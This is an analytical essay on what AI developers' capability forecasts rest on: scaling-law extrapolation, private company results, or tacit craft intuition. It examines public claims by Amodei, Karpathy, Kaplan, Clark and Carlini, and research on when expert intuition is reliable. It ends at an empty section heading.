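# Craft Intuition and Scaling-Law Extrapolation in AI Developers' Forecasts

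## Three grounds for an AI developer's forecast

AI developers often make trajectory claims, which are statements about what AI systems will be able to do by some date or how fast they will improve. A developer, or insider, is anyone who works or recently worked on building frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), including the heads of the laboratories. Journalists and most other people defer to insiders on these claims, though Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue against doing so in *Is AI progress slowing down?* The deference assumes that developers know something others do not. They probably do, but they have more than one kind of knowledge.

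Suppose an engineer at a large AI company says that by the end of 2028 AI systems will complete, without help, software projects that take a skilled programmer a month. She may be relying on craft intuition, a feel for what will work in training that a person gains by practice and finds hard to put into words. After years of training models, she may feel that the next generation has plenty of room left to improve. She may instead be relying on explicit extrapolation, which means fitting a stated curve to stated data and taking values from beyond the data. For example, she may have plotted the length of task that successive models complete, fitted a line and read off the date at which it reaches a month. Or she may be relying on private results, which are measurements or models that exist inside a company and that the public cannot see, such as an unreleased model she watched finish a two-week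 project.

A developer may base the same forecast on a fitted scaling trend, a private result, or intuition, and each gives the audience a different reason to believe it. Anyone with the data can check a fitted trend. A private result usually becomes public within months. Outsiders can judge intuition only by how the engineer's earlier hunches turned out.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss,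 and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long guide to its own training runs.

Compute is the amount of calculation in a run. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Lockwood, in notes on how laboratories plan their runs, gives the example of a machine that performs 10^18 FLOP per second and runs for 64 days. At full speed, it would perform about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

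After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) is a practitioner's attempt to write down what people learn by training models. It says that RL is now the larger part of the work and that much of the difficulty is in building the tasks and checkers.

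Each run follows a recipe, the full set of choices behind it, including the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the data mix (the shares of web text, computer code and mathematics), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment). A poor recipe can cause an instability, in which the loss jumps or diverges. Other faults take longer to appear. Beren describes bugs that leak a trace of the upcoming tokens to the model. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak, so small-scale tests look fine, but then the large run collapses and nobody can see why.

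### The simplest scaling law

Explicit extrapolation works, where it works, because loss falls smoothly as compute grows, provided the recipe holds up. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and compute. The simplest one uses compute alone:

L = ε + a·C^(−b)

L is the loss at the end of a run, and C is the compute used in the run. ε (epsilon) is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developers used, since no reader could guess every next word of a text. The size of the gap above that floor depends on a, and b sets how quickly the gap shrinks as C grows. If b were 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration, ten times the compute would multiply the gap by 10^(−0.1), about 0.79, removing roughly a fifth of it. Halving the gap would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times the compute. The exponents in OpenAI's 2020 paper on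 scaling laws are also small, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats that paper's steady curves as evidence of poor efficiency.

The floor matters for extrapolation because a formula without it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so its predicted loss keeps falling indefinitely. The interactive charts in *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* offer both versions, and the one without a floor predicts losses that are too low at very large compute.

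To use the formula, developers train a series of small models with the same recipe, record C and L for each, find the best-fitting values of ε, a and b, and then enter the C of the large run they are considering. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher whom Willison (2023) quotes, points out that this lets a team propose a run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the model will be useful. He calls the quantities the laws predict "coarse-but-useful measures", which seems about right.

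A clear example comes from spring 2026, when Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, was about to start a 10^23 FLOP run on a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. Before the launch, the team recorded the loss it expected, 2.252. Liang (2026) explained in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team wanted to know before training began that the model would be good. Outsiders can check such a forecast without access to the team's instincts.

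Marin has gone further with Delphi, a family of models trained to fit such curves. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public page for one of the smaller models, links to the other models, the data behind the charts, and software that rebuilds the training text from public sources. Outsiders can therefore redo the fit, which Marin says came within 0.2% for the largest run.

The formula, though, predicts only the loss L on one particular body of text. Beren considers it a separate question whether a lower loss there improves the abilities people care about. He adds that no scaling law for RL has gained the wide public acceptance that the pretraining laws have. Getting from L to the engineer's claims about month-long software projects therefore takes several further inferences.

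### Knowing more than one can tell

Craft intuition is harder to show. An engineer might read a few hundred documents from a proposed data mix, look at the proportions and say, without running an experiment, that the model will come out worse. A newcomer might disagree because the mix contains many papers from arXiv, the online archive, and scientific papers seem like the best text there is. Hugging Face warns that training on arXiv does not reliably produce stronger models and can hurt small ones, because the papers are specialised and their style is narrow. An engineer who has seen that happen a couple of times may distrust a similar mix on sight, whether or not she can explain why.

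The classic account of such abilities is *The Tacit Dimension*, by the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. It starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how we do it. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit.

The sociologist Harry Collins found tacit knowledge in the laboratory. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new design of laser that American laboratories already had working. Every scientist who succeeded had talked to someone with the knowledge, and none did it from written sources alone. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, one hidden requirement concerned the inductance of an electrical lead at the top of the device. Builders who copied an existing laser fitted a short lead without knowing why it worked.

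Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but don't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realize somebody needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language, and a person acquires it by taking part. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins held that people can in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, as far as anyone can foresee. He gave the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable.

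A working engineer might say that model training surely involves relational knowledge, and guess that it involves more of that than any other kind. Guides to training suggest the same. Hugging Face writes that published reports leave out the debugging, the sudden loss spikes and many of the decisions. Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The two texts share whole phrases, so they are hardly independent evidence. Bodily knowledge plays a smaller part, unless it includes an engineer's ability to see trouble in a loss curve before being able to name it, which is close to Polanyi's example of recognising a face. The field's shared sense of which published tricks will still work at a larger scale, or of when a model is good enough to release, looks like collective knowledge.

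If most of the craft is relational, developers can turn much of it into something outsiders can check. For example, the engineer judged the data mix by feel, but developers can answer the same question by experiment. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how developers choose pretraining data, describes the two usual methods: train small models on each candidate dataset and compare them, or fit scaling laws across several small model sizes and project upwards. Hugging Face also recommends experiments, because hypotheses about what should work often fail in practice.

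The laser case raises a further difficulty with crediting developers with tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the objection that the builders with the short leads had no knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, and had copied something that worked. AI laboratories copy too. Hugging Face notes that the Qwen team started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's, because a proven design includes years of other people's corrections. A team can train an excellent model this way without knowing which of its choices mattered, so success of this kind is rather weak evidence that its members can sense where the next obstacle lies.

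### News from inside the company

A developer who has seen an unreleased model at work can forecast what it will do without craft intuition or scaling-law extrapolation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders recount that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten. During those months, an OpenAI employee could have described what the next model would do and looked like a skilled forecaster. Buck guesses, though he says he is unsure, that the whole information advantage of working at such a company amounts to seeing about 2.5 months ahead.

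Developers can also extrapolate from private results. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text, before DeepMind published them. Anyone who forecast from those laws in that period was extrapolating from a curve that outsiders could not see. Collins would class such secrets as relational tacit knowledge, along with habits that nobody thinks to mention. When judging forecasts, it is better to separate secret results from craft intuition, because a company can quickly publish a benchmark score but not a researcher's intuition.

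### Sorting a claim

Three questions do most of the work of telling the grounds apart.

1. Does the claim name a data series and a fit?
2. Could someone who has never trained a model rerun it from public data?
3. Would the date move if one took away the speaker's feel?

Marin's figure of 2.252 easily passes the first test. The claim "Progress shows no sign of slowing" does not, although it may be based on a data series. The obvious step is to ask the speaker which one. Naming a series shows only that an extrapolation exists, not that the forecast came from it, because people sometimes draw a line through the data after they have made up their minds.

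Rerunning a forecast is easier than making one. It took skill to design the Delphi recipe, which includes a rule for changing the learning rate as runs get longer, but someone without that skill can still refit the curve from the published numbers. An outsider cannot rerun a forecast if the numbers are private, or if the forecaster dropped some data points for reasons she cannot state.

The question about the date is the hardest because it is counterfactual. If a statistician with the same public series but no experience of training models also arrives at the end of 2028, then the engineer's intuition did not change her date, though it may have affected her confidence. If the statistician gets 2031 instead, the three-year difference may come from craft intuition, in this case the engineer's sense that RL can still improve a lot, or from the model she saw on Tuesday.

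Most forecasts combine a public trend with a judgement that the trend will continue. Lockwood, for instance, cites scaling laws as the reason Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could say that artificial general intelligence might be a few thousand days away. But scaling laws do not include time, so to get a date from one, a forecaster has to assume that companies will keep buying compute at some rate, that falling loss will keep producing useful abilities, and that no training run will fail in a way that engineers cannot fix.

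Disagreement about what developers know centers on those suppositions. Narayanan and colleagues think that deep technical expertise adds little to "crude trend extrapolation", that private information gives developers a few months' advantage at most, and that business and social factors matter at least as much as technical ones. They argue that developers overrate the technical side and become overconfident. Beren's account of training offers some support for the other side. He says that scaling works only while the objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure all work together, and that these constraints grow more demanding with size. Someone who has struggled with all five might notice earlier than a statistician that one of them is about to fail. That would be a real advantage, but knowing how a trend can break is not enough to predict the year it will. Developers also can't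 settle the matter by introspection because, as Collins observes, the different kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who has them.

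## What developers say their forecasts rest on

Many developers explain their forecasts in public, and a listener can apply the three sorting questions to each explanation. One of the fullest comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he thought human-level systems were one year away and not ten.

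### Amodei's seven factors

Amodei traces his view to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He was writing about AI in general, when researchers were also building robots and game-playing systems, and he argued that clever new methods matter very little. As he remembers it, he listed seven things that do matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, training time, an objective that can keep scaling (such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL), normalization, and conditioning. The last two keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range so that training stays stable.

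Of the seven factors, only compute, data quantity and training time are simple quantities. The other four depend at least partly on skill, since someone has to judge whether a data mix is broad enough and notice numerical problems. So the hypothesis plays down cleverness, but it still needs a good deal of craft to hold. Amodei would probably reply that any competent team can get these things right. Beren, who thinks the constraints tighten as training runs grow, might be less confident.

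Amodei's best evidence that broad training data matters is the change he watched from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of text (mostly fan fiction, he thinks), and getting better at that text did little to improve its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line, though nobody had trained it to do so. He expects RL to follow the same path, from mathematics contests to computer code to a wide range of tasks. This is an argument by analogy, and it may well be more convincing to someone who saw the first transition than to someone who only read about it.

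Patel objected that RL has no public scaling law, a gap Beren also points out. Amodei replied that other companies have published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. Outsiders can check those results, and Forethought reproduces one such chart, in which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on the AIME contest rises smoothly with training compute. Amodei also said that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks. His argument depends more on this private result, because one contest is weak evidence for a claim about general ability.

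### Where the near date comes from

Amodei gave different odds for different claims. In 2019, when he first saw models improve with scale, he put the chance that scaling would lead all the way at about 50%. "I thought I saw something," he told Patel. By 2026 he put the chance at 90% that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. By the definition Patel read back to him, such systems can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, and interact with the physical world.

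He arrived at the 90% by subtracting about 5% for disruptions, such as turmoil inside the companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He subtracted another 5% or so for tasks whose results are hard to verify, like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, because RL depends on scoring results. These are rough numbers, since later in the same conversation he put the ten-year claim at 95% or 99%.

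Amodei gave the near date much lower odds, saying it was "more like a 50/50 thing" that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. He had earlier written that it would come in 2026, maybe 2027, and he told Patel this was his hunch and he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

The numbers Amodei mentioned in the interview are not enough to derive his date of 2026 or 2027 for a "country of geniuses." Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. Scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, had risen from around 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. By his own estimate, coding models had sped up work by 5% six months earlier and by 15% to 20% at the time of the interview. The compute that the industry builds was roughly tripling every year. None of these series directly measures progress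 toward a country of geniuses. A perfect OSWorld score would show mastery of that test, and revenue measures what customers will pay. Amodei declined to extend the revenue curve, the best measured of the four, and guessed that it would bend somewhat during 2026.

He seems to use "the exponential" more loosely, to describe models' progress from a smart high-school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. These steps are in order but have no fixed distance between them, so nobody can tell from them how many months of progress separate a good doctoral student from a Nobel laureate.

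A statistician with no feel for training would look at the same four trends and agree that models will get much better. That agreement is strong support for a ten-year forecast, which can be right even if its estimate of the pace is far off, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2027 and 2030. The near date depends on the hunch, which answers the third sorting question about as clearly as it is ever answered.

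The hunch may not be craft intuition, though. Amodei told Patel that he can see some things others can't, but that this now probably comes more from what he sees inside Anthropic and the decisions he has to make than from any great research insight. He runs a company of 2,500 people and finds concrete research insight much harder to come by than he did two or three years ago. When they discussed how companies serve models with very long inputs, he said he had known such details in the days of GPT-3 but could no longer follow them. So his near date seems to rest on private results and on a craft he practised some years ago. If Buck's guess is right that working inside a company gives about two and a half months of foresight, private results can't explain much of the gap between one year and ten.

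### What the compute orders reveal

Patel pressed Amodei on whether confidence in his near-term forecast should lead him to buy all the compute he could, since a market for Nobel-quality AI workers would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei answered that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Because a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, he had to choose then how much compute to have at the end of 2027. If revenue grew tenfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $1 trillion, and he could in theory commit to spending that much a year on compute. But if revenue came to even $800 billion, he said, there would be "no hedge on earth" that could keep Anthropic from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to about $250 billion, and tenfold growth that came a year late would bring it to $100 billion.

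Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared this with other companies' spending. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for data centers and other infrastructure in the United States, while Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion. The comparison is loose because those companies are much bigger and sell computing to others. Amodei accepted that Anthropic spends somewhat less than some rivals. He said it had bought enough computing to do well in fairly optimistic cases, but not enough to meet demand in a year of tenfold growth.

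Amodei's refusal to place the giant order rules out near-certainty about when the revenue will arrive but little else, and he may still believe his own forecast. Suppose that, compared with the cautious plan, the order would triple Anthropic's value if the revenue came on time and leave the company worthless if it didn't. An owner who cared only about the average outcome would place the order whenever the chance of on-time revenue was above one in three, while an owner who also wanted the company to survive might refuse even at 90%. The refusal fits the 50/50 odds Amodei stated, and it is a good reason to include those odds when repeating "2026 or 2027".

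Amodei also explained that he is fairly sure about the technology but unsure how fast customers will adopt it. He said the models might arrive in a year or two, and the trillions in revenue might take another one or two years, or conceivably five. Patel objected that if existing firms were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own firms, and an AI company could put them to work on AI research. He suggested that Amodei's plans would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years off. Amodei rejected this, saying he found it hard to see a world without trillions in revenue before 2030.

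Part of his answer undercuts the split between technology and adoption. Asked why he hadn't signed for $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, he first said that nobody could produce that much, and then that the company would go bankrupt if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead. That would be a delay in the technology itself, not in adoption, and he had said a delay of that size would not surprise him. A buyer might hope to resell compute ordered too early, but if AI progress came late for Anthropic, it would probably come late for everyone, and the resale price would be low.

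Amodei also pointed to the industry as a whole, where orders look closer to his forecast. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centers that year and that construction would triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. But those figures assume three years of tripling, so they are a forecast about purchases and can't serve as independent evidence for a forecast about AI.

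### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a much later date. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why he talked about the decade of agents when others in the industry were announcing the year of agents. Karpathy said he was reacting to over-prediction. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire to work with you. He was impressed by current agents and used them daily, but said they lacked intelligence, could not operate a computer well enough and did not remember what people told them. He expected solving these problems to take about a decade. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate as "at least a decade", which is a little firmer than what he said.

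Patel then asked Karpathy why he chose ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on "a bit of my own intuition" and some extrapolation from his experience. He had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems looked difficult but solvable to him, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

Karpathy called his forecast an extrapolation, but it has no data series or fitted curve, so outsiders can't reproduce it. The date rests entirely on his intuition, which may still have value, and he described the cases behind it. Around 2013 the field turned to reinforcement learning on Atari games, which he considers a misstep that the early OpenAI shared. His own project there, part of an effort called Universe, tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He says it came far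 too early, because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Researchers first had to build language models, and people now train such agents on top of them. He concluded that the field has several times tried to build the complete agent before an essential part existed.

That is knowledge about the history of forecasts more than a feel for training runs, and much of it could be written down. A historian could collect the predictions from those 15 years, record how late each one came true, and check whether a decade is a sensible average delay.

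Amodei has lived through much of the same history and draws the opposite lesson. He told Patel that people once argued models could handle syntax but not meaning, and later that they could not reason. In his view, most of these barriers dissolved as compute grew. He thinks the inability to learn on the job, which is on Karpathy's list of defects, may not be a barrier either. Karpathy expects something like a good intern in about ten years, whereas Amodei gives even odds of something like a Nobel laureate within three. They disagree about whether another missing part lies ahead, and no public curve can settle that because such curves are fitted to the past.

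### Kaplan's curves

Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who is Anthropic's chief science officer, comes closer to explicit extrapolation. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young founders in June 2025, he began with the pretraining curves he and his colleagues had plotted in 2019, which he called "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy" (Kaplan, 2025). For reinforcement learning, he cited the researcher Andy Jones, who, working alone on perhaps a single graphics chip, trained models to play the simple board game Hex and found that their ratings also fell on straight lines. For abilities, he cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by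 how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's trend passes the first two tests because it is based on a specified data series and fit, and someone who has never trained a model can rerun it. Clark, whose own forecast comes below, puts the time horizon of the best model of early 2026 at about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. A working month is about 160 hours, a little under four doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028. The horizons Clark lists have grown faster, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to those 12 hours, or roughly one doubling every five months. At that pace, models would reach month-long tasks in summer 2027. The imaginary engineer who expected month-long software projects by the end of 2028 could have got her date from either calculation without using intuition, though she wanted the projects done reliably and both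 calculations use a 50% success rate.

Turning the series into a date for human-level AI also requires choosing which task length counts as human-level, and the fit doesn't determine that. Kaplan's *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025), a talk at the Perimeter Institute, gives a date in its title. If human-level means tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, the seven-month doubling gets there around the middle of 2030. If it means tasks of a month, the same trend gets there two years sooner. In his June talk to founders, two months later, Kaplan also listed things that models still needed, including memory and the knowledge an employee builds up inside an organisation, and he judged that these would be relatively simple to supply.

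Kaplan trusts the curves because they have already held over many orders of magnitude, so they will probably hold for a good while longer. An audience member asked how ability can grow slowly with compute on a scaling law while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially with time. According to *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a bilingual summary of the talk, Kaplan said he did not know. He guessed that slightly smarter models notice and correct more of their own errors, which could double the length of the tasks they can complete.

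According to the summary, when a run does worse than a scaling law predicts, Kaplan first suspects a mistake in the training, such as a poor architecture, a missed bottleneck or a loss of numerical precision. In his roughly five years of experience, apparent failures of the laws had regularly turned out to be his team's own errors, and he would want a great deal of evidence before believing that a law had stopped working. He uses the laws mainly to diagnose such errors.

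As a working habit, it makes sense for developers to blame their own errors when a training run falls short of the scaling curve. The habit also shows that an apparently mechanical forecast depends partly on craft. The curve describes runs that went well, so anyone who extends it is betting that engineers will find the next mistake, as they found the earlier ones. But a team that blames every shortfall on its own errors may take a long time to recognise a real limit. People outside the company don't see the failed runs, so they can't tell how many shortfalls there have been.

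Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, reasons in a similar way about a different shortfall. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses his remarks on models that do well on benchmarks but disappoint in real use. He speculated that RL training or poor data curation might be the cause. The post argues that he should suspect the benchmarks first, and that researchers should build better ones. Sutskever's explanation is the kind that comes naturally to someone who has trained models, and it may be correct. It doesn't provide a forecast date, but it is a reason for caution about dates based on benchmark scores.

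### Clark's odds

In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement, and 30% for 2027 (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He wrote that his reasoning "stems primarily from public information", meaning research papers and the products companies release.

Most of Clark's evidence is open to anyone. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Clark also used a task that only Anthropic reports on, in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small language model. The average speedup was 2.9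 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026, and he notes that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. Outsiders can plot those numbers but can't easily reproduce them. He also drew on personal contacts that most outsiders lack, remarking that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems.

The word "primarily" seems fair, but no curve fitted to those scores yields the 60%. Clark describes a set of flawed benchmarks whose aggregate trend he finds persuasive. Several are close to their ceilings, and a score of 95% can't rise much further however much AI improves. His date depends on a judgement about creativity. He doesn't expect the event in 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some unorthodox ideas, and AI systems have not yet produced these in a major way. Someone who thought creativity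 mattered less would forecast an earlier date from the same data.

If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, Clark's figures imply a 43% chance that it happens during 2028 (30 points out of the remaining 70). Someone extending a trend would be expected to give 2029 a good chance too. Clark instead writes that failure by the end of 2028 would probably reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach that people would have to invent something to fix. His date works more like a deadline for the present method. This is useful to sceptics because it commits him in advance to how he would interpret a miss.

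He doubts that craft intuition is much of a bottleneck. He says AI advances mostly through the unglamorous work of scaling up a system that works, fixing what breaks and scaling again. A researcher's intuition helps in choosing which settings to vary, but a machine can search for those too. Kaplan similarly told the founders that progress had not come from researchers suddenly getting smart, and that "we're turning that crank". Amodei's seven factors make the same point, so three developers whom the public credits with special insight all say it does not drive progress. Because they founded a company together, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three.

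### Carlini's error bars

Nicholas Carlini had studied language models for years when he published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025. Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they were only cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in the middle. He was joining Anthropic the following week but stressed that he had "no inside information whatsoever", so his essay is a rare example of a forecast based on experience without private results.

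Carlini's first argument is his own record. When he went back over talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021, he found that he had been plainly wrong. Although he worked closely with language models, he had treated them as toys, even after GPT-3 and a Google model that could explain jokes. Around 2021 he felt fairly sure that training on next-token prediction could never produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs.

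Carlini's second argument is that nobody has found a law of nature that limits language models in the way that physics limits how high a balloon can rise. The models seem to cross every line that someone says they can't. He still believes that something fundamental will get in the way, though he admits that he has "no evidence that this line exists". His only reason is that people who scale anything across many orders of magnitude tend to meet problems they did not foresee. Kaplan, by contrast, thinks that a trend which has lasted through so many orders of magnitude has earned some trust. Carlini concedes that when someone has shown a trend across six orders of magnitude and expects three more, the burden may be on the doubter to explain why it would stop.

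Carlini's example of a trend that stopped is NASA's share of the US federal budget, which began at 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. An intelligent observer in the mid-1960s might have forecast a base on the Moon. Five years later the share had halved, and it never recovered. The trend had depended on funding, and it ended because voters lost interest, not because the engineers lacked skill. Carlini sees a parallel in the cost of the largest language-model training runs, which by his figures rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions in five years. Expertise in rocket engines would not have helped anyone predict the budget vote, and a developer's intuition about training may be no more help in predicting how long investors will keep paying.

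Clark's benchmark figures show that progress hasn't stalled in the year and a half since Carlini wrote. That rules out some of the slower futures in his range, but a range that wide is hard to refute and gives little help to someone deciding how much compute to order for next year.

### Sales talk and afterthoughts

The account above takes the developers' reasons at face value. Amodei and Kaplan help to run a company that raises money on the expectation of fast progress, and Karpathy complained of over-prediction in the industry. A sincere speaker can also be mistaken about where a belief came from. Carlini declined to make a technical argument because he suspects that most people decide what they want to believe and then look for evidence. Amodei's account of his 50/50 estimate in 2019 is open to this doubt. He gave the account seven years later, after the bet had succeeded, and people who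 felt equally sure about ideas that failed rarely give long interviews about them.

A forecast based on a named data series can be checked whatever the speaker's motive. Even if Kaplan cited METR's doubling time to please investors, anyone could look up what METR measured. This is a strong reason to prefer such forecasts, but it doesn't protect against selection. A speaker who wants to impress can choose the curves that rise fastest, so a careful listener has to look for the ones left out. Clark is fairly open about where he lacks a curve. For the design of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on its chips, he says that no benchmark is popular enough to show progress over time, and he offers a handful of research projects instead.

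The reply also doesn't support the parts of a forecast that have no data series behind them, and in these cases those parts determine the date. Nobody can check Amodei's hunch or Karpathy's estimate of a decade against data today. Listeners can only wait, look at how earlier dated claims turned out, or watch what the speakers do when they have something to lose by being wrong. Amodei's compute orders are therefore better evidence than his wording, although they reflect his confidence about revenue as much as about technology.

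Self-interest can push forecasts in more than one direction. A chief executive who wanted only to excite investors would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company, or to call his best-known forecast date a hunch.

The table sets out each claim, the reason its author gave and the thing that fixes the date.

| Claim | Stated ground | What supplies the date |
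|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to Patel: a country of geniuses within ten years, 90% | Scaling of compute and data; a short list of ways it could fail | Mostly the trend, because the window is wide |
| Amodei, to Patel: the same in 2026 or 2027, about 50/50 | The same trends, plus what he sees inside Anthropic | A hunch |
| Karpathy, to Patel: agents that work like an employee in about a decade | Some 15 years of watching predictions | Feel |
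| Kaplan: human-level AI by 2030 | Scaling laws and METR's doubling time | The doubling time, plus a choice of what counts as human-level |
| Clark: an AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028, about 60% | Mainly public benchmarks | A judgement about how much creativity research needs |
| Carlini: anything from expert-level AI in three to five years to a plateau | No known limit, and his own past errors | No single date |

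## Expert judgement against trend extrapolation in other fields

Amodei's near-term date, Karpathy's ten-year estimate and Clark's 60% estimate each depend partly on a judgement that nobody else can reproduce. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1950s, mostly among clinicians, soldiers and firefighters. More recently, economists have tested how well simple trend lines predict the cost of technologies. Findings from both fields give a fair idea of when to rely on a developer's intuition and when to prefer a fitted trend line.

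### When to trust a hunch

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, published a joint paper on it, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuition works. He and his colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of only one option, rather than weighing two against each other as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't make it work.

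Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each assessment he was convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his conviction didn't weaken. He named this the illusion of validity.

The two men agreed on the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up a memory that contains the answer. A nurse senses that an infant is gravely ill in much the same way that someone notices a friend looks tired. Such intuition can be reliable only if the environment contains stable cues to what will happen next and the expert has a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

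Kahneman and Klein call an environment with stable cues "high-validity". A burning building is an example, because there are probably early signs that it is about to collapse. The price of a single share lacks such cues, because it would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Kahneman and Klein class long-range political forecasting with share prices, citing a study by Philip Tetlock in which experienced specialists forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

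People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy, repeats his example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist knows how weather systems develop and has plenty of current data. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and his predictions came true because this spread the disease.

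The same person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Kahneman also sees it as a source of overconfidence, because professionals who get good feedback on short-term questions come to feel equally sure about long-term ones.

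### Clinicians and formulas

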